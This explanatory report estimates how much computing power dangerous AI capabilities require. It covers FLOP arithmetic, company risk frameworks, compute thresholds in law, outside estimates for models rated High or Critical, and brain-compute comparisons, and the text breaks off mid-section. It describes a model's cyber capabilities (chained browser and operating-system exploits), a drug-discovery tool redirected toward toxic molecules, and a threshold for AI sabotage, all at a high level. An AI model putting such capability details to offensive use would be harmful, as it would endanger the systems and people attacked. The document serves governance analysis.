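# How much computing power dangerous AI capabilities require, and whether it already exists

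## What is being measured, and which capabilities count as dangerous?

Modern AI models are neural networks, which are very large sets of adjustable numbers called parameters. A computer tunes these numbers by processing text, images and other data. Tuning a model and later using it both require enormous amounts of simple arithmetic. In the field, "compute" means both this arithmetic and the machines that do it. More compute has generally produced more capable models, and developers have kept increasing the amount they use. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* (2025), by Matteo Pistillo and colleagues, cites estimates that the compute used for notable models grew by a factor of four to five each year between 2010 and May 2024.

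As AI models improved, their developers began to name abilities that would make a model dangerous. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the leading companies, each publish a risk framework, which lists such abilities and the safeguards each one requires. The lists include help with biological weapons, autonomous cyberattack and the automation of AI research itself. The amount of computing power needed to build and run a model with these abilities affects how governments can respond. If it is more than anyone owns, governments have time to act before someone builds that much, but if a fraction of one existing data centre is enough, limits on future construction would come too late.

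OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its model Astra had reached the highest cybersecurity level in the company's framework. OpenAI trained Astra on existing chips, so this partly answers whether enough computing power already exists. It is still unclear how much computing power it takes to reach the other thresholds, how fast that requirement falls as methods improve, and how small a project could still meet it.

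### From chips and gigawatts to FLOP

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal points. The total number of FLOP in a training run measures how much computation went into a model. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a chip or data centre computes. Pistillo and colleagues compare the total to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, FLOP/s is the car's speed.

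The usual yardstick for speed is Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022. It performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, which uses sixteen binary digits for each number. At 8-bit precision its nominal speed doubles, so a speed quoted without the precision is ambiguous by a factor of two. Analysts add up different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents. One of Nvidia's later Blackwell chips, at about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, counts as two and a half H100s. The conversion accounts for arithmetic speed but not for memory or the links between chips, which often determine how well a chip runs a finished model.

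No large workload runs at peak speed, because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and some break down. A workload's utilisation is the share of peak speed it achieves, often 30 to 50% in large training runs. Meta reported 38 to 43% for the largest Llama 3 model, which it trained in 2024 on up to 16,000 H100s.

With these quantities one can work out what a cluster of chips could train. Take 100,000 H100s, running for 100 days at 40% utilisation:

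- Peak speed: 100,000 × 10^15 FLOP/s = 10^20 FLOP/s
- Achieved speed: 10^20 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s
- Time: 100 days × 86,400 seconds = 8.64 × 10^6 seconds
- Total: 4 × 10^19 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP

The factors are multiplied together, so an error in any one of them changes the result by the same proportion. The same run comes to 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP at 30% utilisation and 4.3 × 10^26 at 50%. That uncertainty is small for estimates that often span several powers of ten.

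News reports usually give a data centre's electrical power rather than its number of chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, but the rest of its server, the network and the cooling roughly double that, to about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. The cluster in the example therefore needs about 140 megawatts. A gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) supports about 700,000 H100s, which would perform 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. A Blackwell chip needs roughly 2.2 kilowatts with everything included, so a gigawatt runs about 450,000 of them, equivalent to 1.1 million H100s. Estimating a site's computing power from its gigawatts therefore requires knowing which chips it holds and whether the figure covers the whole site or only the computers.

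A second way to calculate the same total uses the model's size and the amount of training data. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token (a token is a word or a piece of one), two to produce a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens uses 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP. In models that activate only part of the network for each token, only the active parameters count. When a developer has not disclosed a model's training compute, outsiders use whichever method they have data for, and if they have data for both, they can check one result against the other.

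### Training, inference, research and effective compute

Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce one model. It includes pre-training, in which the model learns from a huge general dataset, and post-training, in which the developer improves it at particular tasks. According to Pistillo and colleagues, however, most published estimates count only the final pre-training run. Leaving out post-training made little difference when it used little compute, but it matters more now that developers also train their models at length by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at tasks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run as a separate undertaking, which it had put on hold while it gathered evidence of safe behaviour.

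Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained model. Producing a token takes about two FLOP per active parameter, a third of what training on a token takes. A single answer therefore uses very little compute compared with a training run, but once a model has processed three times as many tokens in use as it did in training, inference has used as much compute as training did. Popular models go far past that point. More inference compute can also make a model more capable, because a user can let it reason for longer or have it attempt a problem many times and keep the best result. The same model may therefore fall short of a capability threshold with a little inference compute and pass it with a lot, so no single number describes the compute a capability needs.

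A developer also uses compute for research, including experiments, trial runs, abandoned designs and, increasingly, AI agents that do research. Estimates of training compute leave nearly all of this out, so the first developer to reach a threshold uses more compute than the figure for its final run. A later developer who knows which methods worked can skip much of the research and may need less compute in total.

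Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods or data that lowers the training compute a given capability needs. To compare models from different years, researchers use effective compute, which is the FLOP that would have been needed to reach the same capability with the methods of a reference year. If a model trained in 2026 uses 10^25 FLOP of training compute, and matching it with 2023 methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, its effective compute in 2023 terms is 10^26 FLOP. Pistillo and colleagues compare this adjustment to the one economists make for inflation, but it is less reliable. Researchers have no agreed way to calculate it, and the result depends on which measure of performance they hold fixed. Nobody trains the old-style model at the larger scale to check the estimate, and for some recent abilities it is unclear whether any amount of compute would have been enough with the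 old methods.

### The capability thresholds

The frameworks describe dangerous capabilities by what a person could do with the model, or what the model could do unaided. The most recent full statement is version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, 2026 and was still listed by Anthropic as current on December 2. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a High and a Critical level in each of three areas. A model needs strong safeguards before release if it reaches High, and during development if it reaches Critical. OpenAI's policy is to halt development at Critical until it has specified the safeguards for that level. Google DeepMind's equivalents are the "critical capability levels" in its Frontier Safety Framework, whose third version dates from September 2025.

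**Biological and chemical weapons.** Anthropic has two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The higher one concerns new weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team (with something like millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from top programmes) could use the model instead of recruiting a world-leading specialist. Anthropic suggests there are only hundreds of these specialists.

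OpenAI's thresholds are similar. It rates a model High if the model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. A model is Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention once connected to laboratory equipment. Google DeepMind's threshold is looser. A model reaches it by giving actors with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale".

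For **cyberattack**, a model reaches OpenAI's High level if it removes the bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems with no human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a high-level goal. Google DeepMind again asks whether the model's help with high-impact attacks adds expected harm at severe scale. Anthropic's table of thresholds has no row for cyberattack.

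**Automated AI research.** Companies have had the most trouble with this threshold because it concerns the speed of a process, which they can't measure by setting a model a task. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace its entire staff of research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five, or if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect and twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. In the second case, automation must also be a plausible cause of much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to further acceleration.

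Doubling the pace of progress here means fitting two years of gains into one. Anthropic's illustration starts from a year in which developers use three times as much compute and methods become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that pace means an 81-fold gain in one year (9 × 9), not 18-fold. Doubling each researcher's productivity would not be enough, because doubling the input to research need not double its output.

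The July revision also clarified the baseline. If progress holds steady only because AI tools make up for a slowdown elsewhere, Anthropic would not count that as crossing the threshold, even though progress would be much slower without the tools. Its reason is that a steady trend gives no grounds to expect a runaway. This matters for forecasts of the compute required, because AI could be doing much of a company's research, on a great many chips, without formally meeting the threshold.

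OpenAI sets its High threshold at the equivalent of giving each of its researchers a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024. Its Critical threshold is either a superhuman research agent or a sustained speedup, in which a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months. The second condition is nominally more than twice the acceleration in Anthropic's threshold. By Anthropic's illustrative arithmetic, five times the pace for a full year would multiply effective compute by 9^5, about 59,000. Nobody could build chips nearly that fast, so nearly all of the gain would have to come from better methods. Google DeepMind has one level for models whose use has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond its historical rate, and another for models that can fully automate the work of any Google team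 engaged in improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

Anthropic adds a fourth threshold, for AI systems that an institution relies on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with consequences for a later catastrophe. Whether a system meets this threshold depends as much on where people deploy it as on what it can do, so an estimate of training compute can't determine the answer.

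These definitions change over time. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the Critical cyber level required working exploits "across all software projects", while the 2025 version requires them in many hardened critical systems. A model could meet the 2025 definition and still fall well short of the 2023 one. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework again, to cover training as well as deployment. A claim that some amount of compute was enough for "Critical" capability therefore needs to give the date of the definition it uses.

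### Where compute enters the frameworks

None of the three companies states a capability threshold in FLOP. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on how the company complies with the law, says that the company's separate Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds.

They have come closest with the threshold for AI research. Anthropic's 2024 policy expressed it as a doubling in the rate of effective scaling. The policy put average growth from 2018 to 2024 at about 35 times a year, so doubling the rate would mean a gain of roughly 1,000 times (35 squared) in one year. The current policy keeps the idea of doubling but uses the ninefold year only as an example. OpenAI's 2023 version gave an example of fully autonomous AI research in which a model finds and validates a twofold improvement in compute efficiency. Both figures describe the speed or results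 of AI research, not the size of the training run that would produce such a model.

Effective compute had a larger role in deciding when to test models. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required it to repeat its dangerous-capability tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold. The policy also required a sixfold buffer, so that a model would trigger the tests well before it reached the dangerous level. The buffer was wider than the testing interval so that no model could go from safe to dangerous between two rounds of tests. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled, and Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, aimed for them at every sixfold increase.

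Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024 because, according to the changelog in its current policy, the science of evaluation was not mature enough for the company to set the buffer's size with confidence. The fourfold trigger survived that revision but is absent from the current policy, which instead calls for a report every three to six months and on the release of any model that is "significantly more capable" than those already analysed. Anthropic had tried to work out how many multiples of compute separated its models from a dangerous capability, and decided that it could not do so reliably even with full access to the models and their training records.

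### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators have done what the companies avoided and written FLOP figures into their texts.

| Measure | Training compute | What the figure triggers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 FLOP | Model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
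| California Senate Bill 1047 (2024) | 10^26, if the training cost over $100 million | Safety duties for developers | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California Transparency in Frontier AI Act (2025) | 10^26 | Incident reports; large developers also publish a risk framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | 10^26 | Similar duties | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

The 10^26 figure thus remains in use in the United States through state laws and no longer through the federal order that introduced it. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy the Californian and European laws. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, in turn describes the companies' voluntary frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

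The laws also differ in what they count. The European total includes all computing meant to enhance the model before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The 2023 order also required reports on any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum speed above 10^20 FLOP/s, which is exactly the peak speed of the 100,000 H100s in the example above. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster performs 10^23 FLOP, the biological threshold, in 42 minutes, 10^25 in about three days and 10^26 in 29 days.

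Both thresholds were based on the compute of the leading models at the time. The EU's threshold of 10^25 covered the largest models, such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. The American order's threshold of 10^26 was just above them, at roughly five times the compute of GPT-4 by the estimate that Pistillo and colleagues use, so that it would cover the next generation but nothing already on the market. No one showed that a model becomes dangerous at either threshold.

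The biological figure was chosen for a different reason. Models that learn from protein or DNA sequences are so much smaller than language models that a limit of 10^26 FLOP would have missed all of them. Small models can still be dangerous, and Pistillo and colleagues cite MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that researchers set to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least. It produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical agents. Even a limit of 10^23 FLOP may be too high to catch the models that matter in such a field, and it is hard to verify how much of a model's training data was biological.

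The legal figures are useful for sorting models. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), argue that training compute is the best available first filter for deciding which general-purpose models deserve scrutiny, but that regulators should not use it alone to decide what safeguards a model needs. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, and outsiders can check it afterwards against records of chip use. Models that use more compute also cost more to train, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. Capability tests are a closer measure of danger, but they cost more, lack common standards and can be run only once the model exists.

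A threshold used as a filter can be less accurate than an estimate of danger would need to be. If it catches a harmless model, the developer does some extra paperwork. Missing a dangerous model is worse, and it can happen in several ways. Pistillo and colleagues report that improvements made after pre-training can be worth a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute. Such improvements alone could make a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP perform like one trained with well over 10^26. Better methods also reduce the compute required from year to year. And particular skills can appear abruptly. In the development of GPT-3, arithmetic performance stayed near zero in the smaller models and then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, though some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring of the tests. The EU's legislators allowed for some of this by letting the European Commission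 move the threshold and designate a model below it if its capabilities match those of models above it.

A ban needs a stricter limit, because preventing a capability means setting the limit below the amount of computing power with which anyone could reach it. This is partly why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt development of superhuman AI, proposes a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the level at which European scrutiny starts.

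## How much compute went into the models that have already crossed thresholds?

Between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI repeatedly decided that a new model's abilities in biology or cybersecurity required stronger safeguards or restricted access. Neither company has published the training compute of these models, so the figures below come from outsiders, mainly Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that keeps databases of AI models, chips and data centres. "ASL-3" in the table is the third of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, a set of protections against misuse of a model and theft of its parameters.

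| Date | Model and domain | Decision | Basis | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, biology | Anthropic's first ASL-3 safeguards | Could not rule the capability out | 1.5 × 10^26, range 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 (Epoch AI, "speculative") |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent, biology | OpenAI's first High rating | Precaution, no definitive evidence | No estimate |
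| August 2025 | GPT-5, biology | High | Precaution, no definitive evidence | No figure, but very likely less than GPT-4.5 (Epoch AI) |
| February 2026 | OpenAI's first High model in cyber | High | "Treated" as High | No estimate |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, cyber | Anthropic withheld it from general release | Large increase in capabilities; no formal cyber threshold | About 1.3 × 10^27 (independent analyst, no error range) |
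| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, cyber | OpenAI's first Critical rating | Found the capability present | No published estimate; chip counts suggest 6 × 10^26 to 4 × 10^27 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, cyber | Critical | Rated as meeting the threshold | No estimate |

The table leaves out Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, which depends on the pace of research as well as on what a model can do.

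### Found, or not ruled out

All three biology decisions were precautions. Anthropic's policy at the time required the stronger safeguards if a model reached a threshold or if the company had not yet established that the model was far enough below it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed ASL-3, and that it might relax the safeguards if further tests showed that the model did not need them. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said the company did not claim to know that the model was dangerous, only that "it's close enough that we can't rule it out".

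OpenAI reached the same position two months later with ChatGPT Agent, a tool that carries out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf. It was the first product the company classified as High in biology (Fortune, 2025). The rating was a precaution, as OpenAI said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It gave the same reason for its rating of GPT-5's reasoning version. In cybersecurity, OpenAI dates the first model it "treated as High" to February 2026. It had used the same verb for its precautionary ratings in biology, so the wording doesn't show whether testers had found the capability.

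Claude Mythos Preview is hard to classify because Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold for a model to cross. Anthropic still decided against general release because of the model's "large increase in capabilities", and instead gave a limited set of partners access for defensive cybersecurity work.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. By September 1, it had concluded that Astra met the threshold. In tests led by human experts, the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chained them together, so that opening a single web page let it run commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. In a separate test on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part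 of Chrome that runs JavaScript, it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

OpenAI's definition refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and a browser and an operating system are only two, so the rating still involved judgement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model, nevertheless states the finding with only one condition, that the model has "the right tools and access". The UK AI Security Institute has since supported the rating for both Astra models, after each defeated the institute's hardest simulated company network.

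### How outsiders estimate undisclosed compute

If a developer discloses a model's size and the amount of training data, the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token gives a good estimate of training compute. Meta disclosed both for Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the two numbers together and then by six gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same figure Epoch AI lists. Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed neither number for the models in the table.

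Analysts often estimate training compute from a developer's hardware rather than a model's parameter count, because chips are harder to hide. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data indicating that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100s for 90 to 100 days. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100. At one-third utilisation, the training run would have used about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, close to Epoch AI's figure of 2.1 × 10^25.

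When there is no evidence on hardware either, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute to models with known compute, then reads the model's compute off the curve. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks. Because methods improve over time, Epoch fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. Epoch tested the method by leaving out models with known compute one at a time and estimating their compute. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high.

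GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is a good test of how far the methods agree. In its study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona. At 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 40% utilisation:

- Low end: 40,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 90 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP
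- High end: 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 165 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP

The ends of this range are unlikely, since both the chip count and the duration would have to be extreme in the same direction. Yet the imputed figure for GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about half the low end. An error of that size is within the range Epoch AI found in its own checks. The likely cause is that GPT-4.5 scored lower than expected for its size, which leads imputation to underestimate its compute. When Epoch AI estimated the model's cost, it relied on the hardware because it had better evidence for the cluster and the duration than for the FLOP.

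Another problem with imputed figures is that they are circular evidence of how much compute a capability needs, because the analyst inferred the compute from the model's ability, based on what such ability usually takes. The figure for Claude Opus 4 is partly circular in this way. Epoch AI started from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose compute it had imputed at 3.6 × 10^25, assumed that Claude Sonnet 4 was a scaled-up successor, and reasoned that Opus 4, as the larger model, must have used more.

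Epoch AI does not impute compute for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because their scores also depend on how much inference compute they use. This explains several of the gaps in the table. One can guess the scale of ChatGPT Agent from OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o3, which performed about as well on the company's tests of dangerous capabilities. Epoch estimated that GPT-4o, the presumed base model for o3's series, took between 1 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and that reasoning training added 1 to 30%. If ChatGPT Agent had a similar origin, its total was between 1 × 10^25 and 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP, less than half of the central estimate for Opus 4.

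### The estimates for Mythos and Astra

The figure of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for the Mythos generation is an independent analyst's estimate of how much compute a leading developer could have devoted to one pre-training run in late 2025. The analyst assumed that the developer had one to two gigawatts of computing capacity and used about 300 megawatts for the run, enough to power 200,000 H100s. Running them for three months at 40% utilisation and 8-bit precision gives 200,000 chips × 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 7.9 × 10^6 seconds, or about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. At 16-bit precision, the total would be half as much.

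The analyst estimated what a 2026 flagship model could have used and judged that Mythos was probably such a model, so none of these inputs is a fact about Mythos itself. A second outside guess, based on Anthropic's overall supply of chips, is about 10^27. The two figures are close, but they rest on the same kind of evidence and could be wrong for the same reasons.

The description of Astra's training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives no compute figure. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that it was the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, the most common type of AI chip. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the run was OpenAI's largest ever and took place at its Stargate site in Texas.

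PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* cites a post by Nvidia's chief executive that identifies the chips as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell. The article's text refers to 100,000 server racks, but each rack holds 72 chips, which would make more than seven million, so Brockman's count of individual chips must be right. The length of the run is less certain. An unofficial tracking page, *GPT 6*, dates the pre-training from about January to July 2026, though the full cluster may not have been in use the whole time.

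At 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, doubled for 8-bit precision, the possible range is wide:

- Low end: 100,000 chips at 16-bit precision, 30% utilisation, 90 days: 5.8 × 10^26 FLOP
- High end: 100,000 chips at 8-bit precision, 50% utilisation, 180 days: 3.9 × 10^27 FLOP

Even the low end of the range for Astra is above the roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI describes Grok 4's training run as the largest known, meaning the largest for which it had enough information to make an estimate. It mostly lacks that information for the leading models of 2026. The range for Astra leaves out the compute for the other models that OpenAI used to supervise the training. According to Axios, this was the first time that such models had played a significant part.

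### Why more compute does not always mean more capability

GPT-4.5 used more training compute than any earlier OpenAI model, but OpenAI did not rate it High in biology. Six months later, the company gave that rating to GPT-5, which very likely used less compute.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to more productive post-training. Until 2024, developers typically spent about a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to train models to reason that made extra post-training much more productive. Epoch roughly estimates that a developer could now get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a model that would have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train could be matched by one that cost $20 million to pre-train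 and $2 million to post-train.

OpenAI might have done better still by applying the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself. According to Epoch, this would have taken too long, because post-training a larger model requires slower and more expensive experiments, as well as training tasks that OpenAI had not yet built. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors to release something, so it post-trained a smaller model as far as it could. GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but its development as a whole probably used more. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's annual spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

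Epoch expected the saving to be temporary. Developers were increasing post-training compute so quickly that tripling it would soon amount to tripling the whole budget, and Epoch doubted they could keep up that pace for much more than a year. A chip shortage had also held back pre-training. Transformer quotes Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, who estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have tied up at least 200,000 of them for months. He did not expect a pre-training run of that size until 2027. If the outside estimates are right, Anthropic completed a run that large by early 2026.

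Mythos is the best evidence that larger pre-training still improves models. Anthropic tracks its models on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Judging from its chart, Mythos Preview scored about eight points higher than Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. A gain of that size would previously have taken about half a year. Claude Opus 4.7, released within days after Mythos, was back on the old trend. Better methods would probably have improved both models, so the difference in size is a natural explanation, but Anthropic has not confirmed it. The company attributes the gains it can identify to human research and keeps the details confidential, and some of that research may have gone into making larger pre-training work.

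Developers also differ in how much capability they get from the same compute. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP (*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, 2025). Grok 4 used roughly three times the central estimate for Claude Opus 4, but Transformer reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than Opus 4 or GPT-5. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Transformer that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result". Allowing for the uncertainty about Opus 4, models of similar ability from the same year differed in training compute by a factor of between 2.5 and 10.

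### Models trained on biological sequences

All the models in the table are general-purpose systems. Epoch AI searched for biology models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and found none. The rule of six also works for models that learn from DNA, with each letter counting as a token. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released one such model, Evo 2, in 2025. It has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which makes 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about a seventieth of the central estimate for Claude Opus 4.

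Training data is a better guide than the FLOP count to how dangerous such a model could be. As a precaution, Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. Including them would have barely changed the training compute but would have given the model knowledge of the organisms that worry biosecurity experts. Because the developers published the model's parameters, someone else could train it further on the missing genomes with a small fraction of the original compute.

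The lower biological thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI concern a novice who wants to make a known weapon, and a novice would get little from a model that scores and generates genetic sequences. A trained biologist trying to design something new might get a great deal from one, so sequence models bear mainly on the higher thresholds, which concern new threats. A general-purpose model that can operate sequence models could supply some of the expertise a novice lacks. Nearly all the training compute in that combination would belong to the general-purpose model, even if the smaller sequence model performed the most dangerous step.

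### What a crossing proves

The compute used to train a model that has a capability is an upper bound on the compute that capability required at that date, with that developer's methods. Because the model's training compute is uncertain, the safe upper bound is the top of the estimated range. For OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold, that is about 4 × 10^27 FLOP as of September 2026.

The biology ratings do not establish a bound in this way, because neither company concluded that its model had the capability. If Claude Opus 4 fell just short, the compute required in May 2025 was more than whatever Opus 4 used. The ratings are still evidence that models trained with around 10^26 FLOP came close enough to worry their testers.

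This kind of upper bound covers only training compute, not compute used for research or inference. Even the training total can be ambiguous. If a larger model wrote some of the training data, it is unclear whether that model's own training should count, a problem Epoch AI also raises.

Models that did not cross a threshold do not give a clear lower bound on the compute required. Anthropic determined that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months before Opus 4, did not need ASL-3 safeguards. Epoch AI estimates that its training used between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and Anthropic told the management scholar Ethan Mollick that it was not a 10^26 FLOP model (quoted in Willison, 2025). The biological threshold may lie somewhere between the two models, but their estimated compute ranges overlap, and Anthropic's methods changed between the two releases.

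When a model falls short of a threshold, we learn only that one way of spending the compute was not enough. Companies generally want the most capable model their chips and schedules allow, and have little reason to train a series of smaller ones to find where a dangerous capability disappears. A developer trying to build the smallest model with Astra's cyber abilities might have needed much less compute than OpenAI used.

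## Can the human brain tell us how much compute is needed?

Training runs can't set an upper bound on the compute required for abilities that no model has yet shown. Forecasters have often used the human brain instead, since it is the one system known to have the full range of human abilities. They estimate how much computation a brain performs, or how much went into forming it, and use the result as a guide to how much a machine with the same abilities would need.

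These estimates concern human-level ability in general. Of the companies' thresholds, they are mainly relevant to the one for automated AI research, because a model that replaces a whole research staff needs most of what a researcher's brain can do. A model can reach a biological or cyber threshold with a much narrower set of skills.

### The brain's computing speed

Most later work uses the estimate in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020). Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods. He gave most weight to counting what brain cells do. A brain has about 10^11 neurons, joined at 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. Each neuron fires an electrical pulse, called a spike, roughly once every one to ten seconds.

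- Spikes arriving at synapses: 10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 per second = 10^13 to 10^15 per second
- Arithmetic to model each arrival: 1 to 100 FLOP
- Total: 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

Working out when each neuron fires takes a similar amount of compute, at 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron. Carlsmith judged that the compute for learning falls within the same range and that the brain's other signals, such as slow-spreading chemicals, would add little.

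Estimates of the brain's computing power depend heavily on whether they count only spikes. Most synapses are idle at any moment, and a simulation that updated all of them every millisecond would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, even at one operation per update. Scaling up one very detailed model of a single neuron to the whole brain suggests about 10^21 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith's second method takes the compute a machine uses to do the job of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. An image classifier of the time used about 10^9 FLOP per image, or 10^10 FLOP/s at the ten images a second that people can recognise. If human-level recognition takes 100 times as much and occupies 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain, the whole brain would need 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, a summary of the work, Carlsmith calls those two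 assumptions "very made-up". Similar calculations from the retina give 10^12 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

The other two methods are weaker checks. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOP/s. The brain could exceed this limit if it computes in ways that erase fewer bits. Comparisons of how fast brains and computers move information give estimates from 10^14 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, though Carlsmith did not vet them.

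Joseph Carlsmith concluded in 2020 that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain, given the right software, and put the chance that it takes more than 10^21 below 10%. A single H100 GPU runs at about 10^15 FLOP/s, so by this estimate it computes about as fast as a brain, leaving aside memory and the links between chips. The estimate doesn't give the minimum compute needed to match the brain, or the compute needed to produce the software, which for a neural network means training.

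### From running a brain to training one

Early forecasters based their predictions on computing speed alone. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted that it would arrive in the late 2020s.

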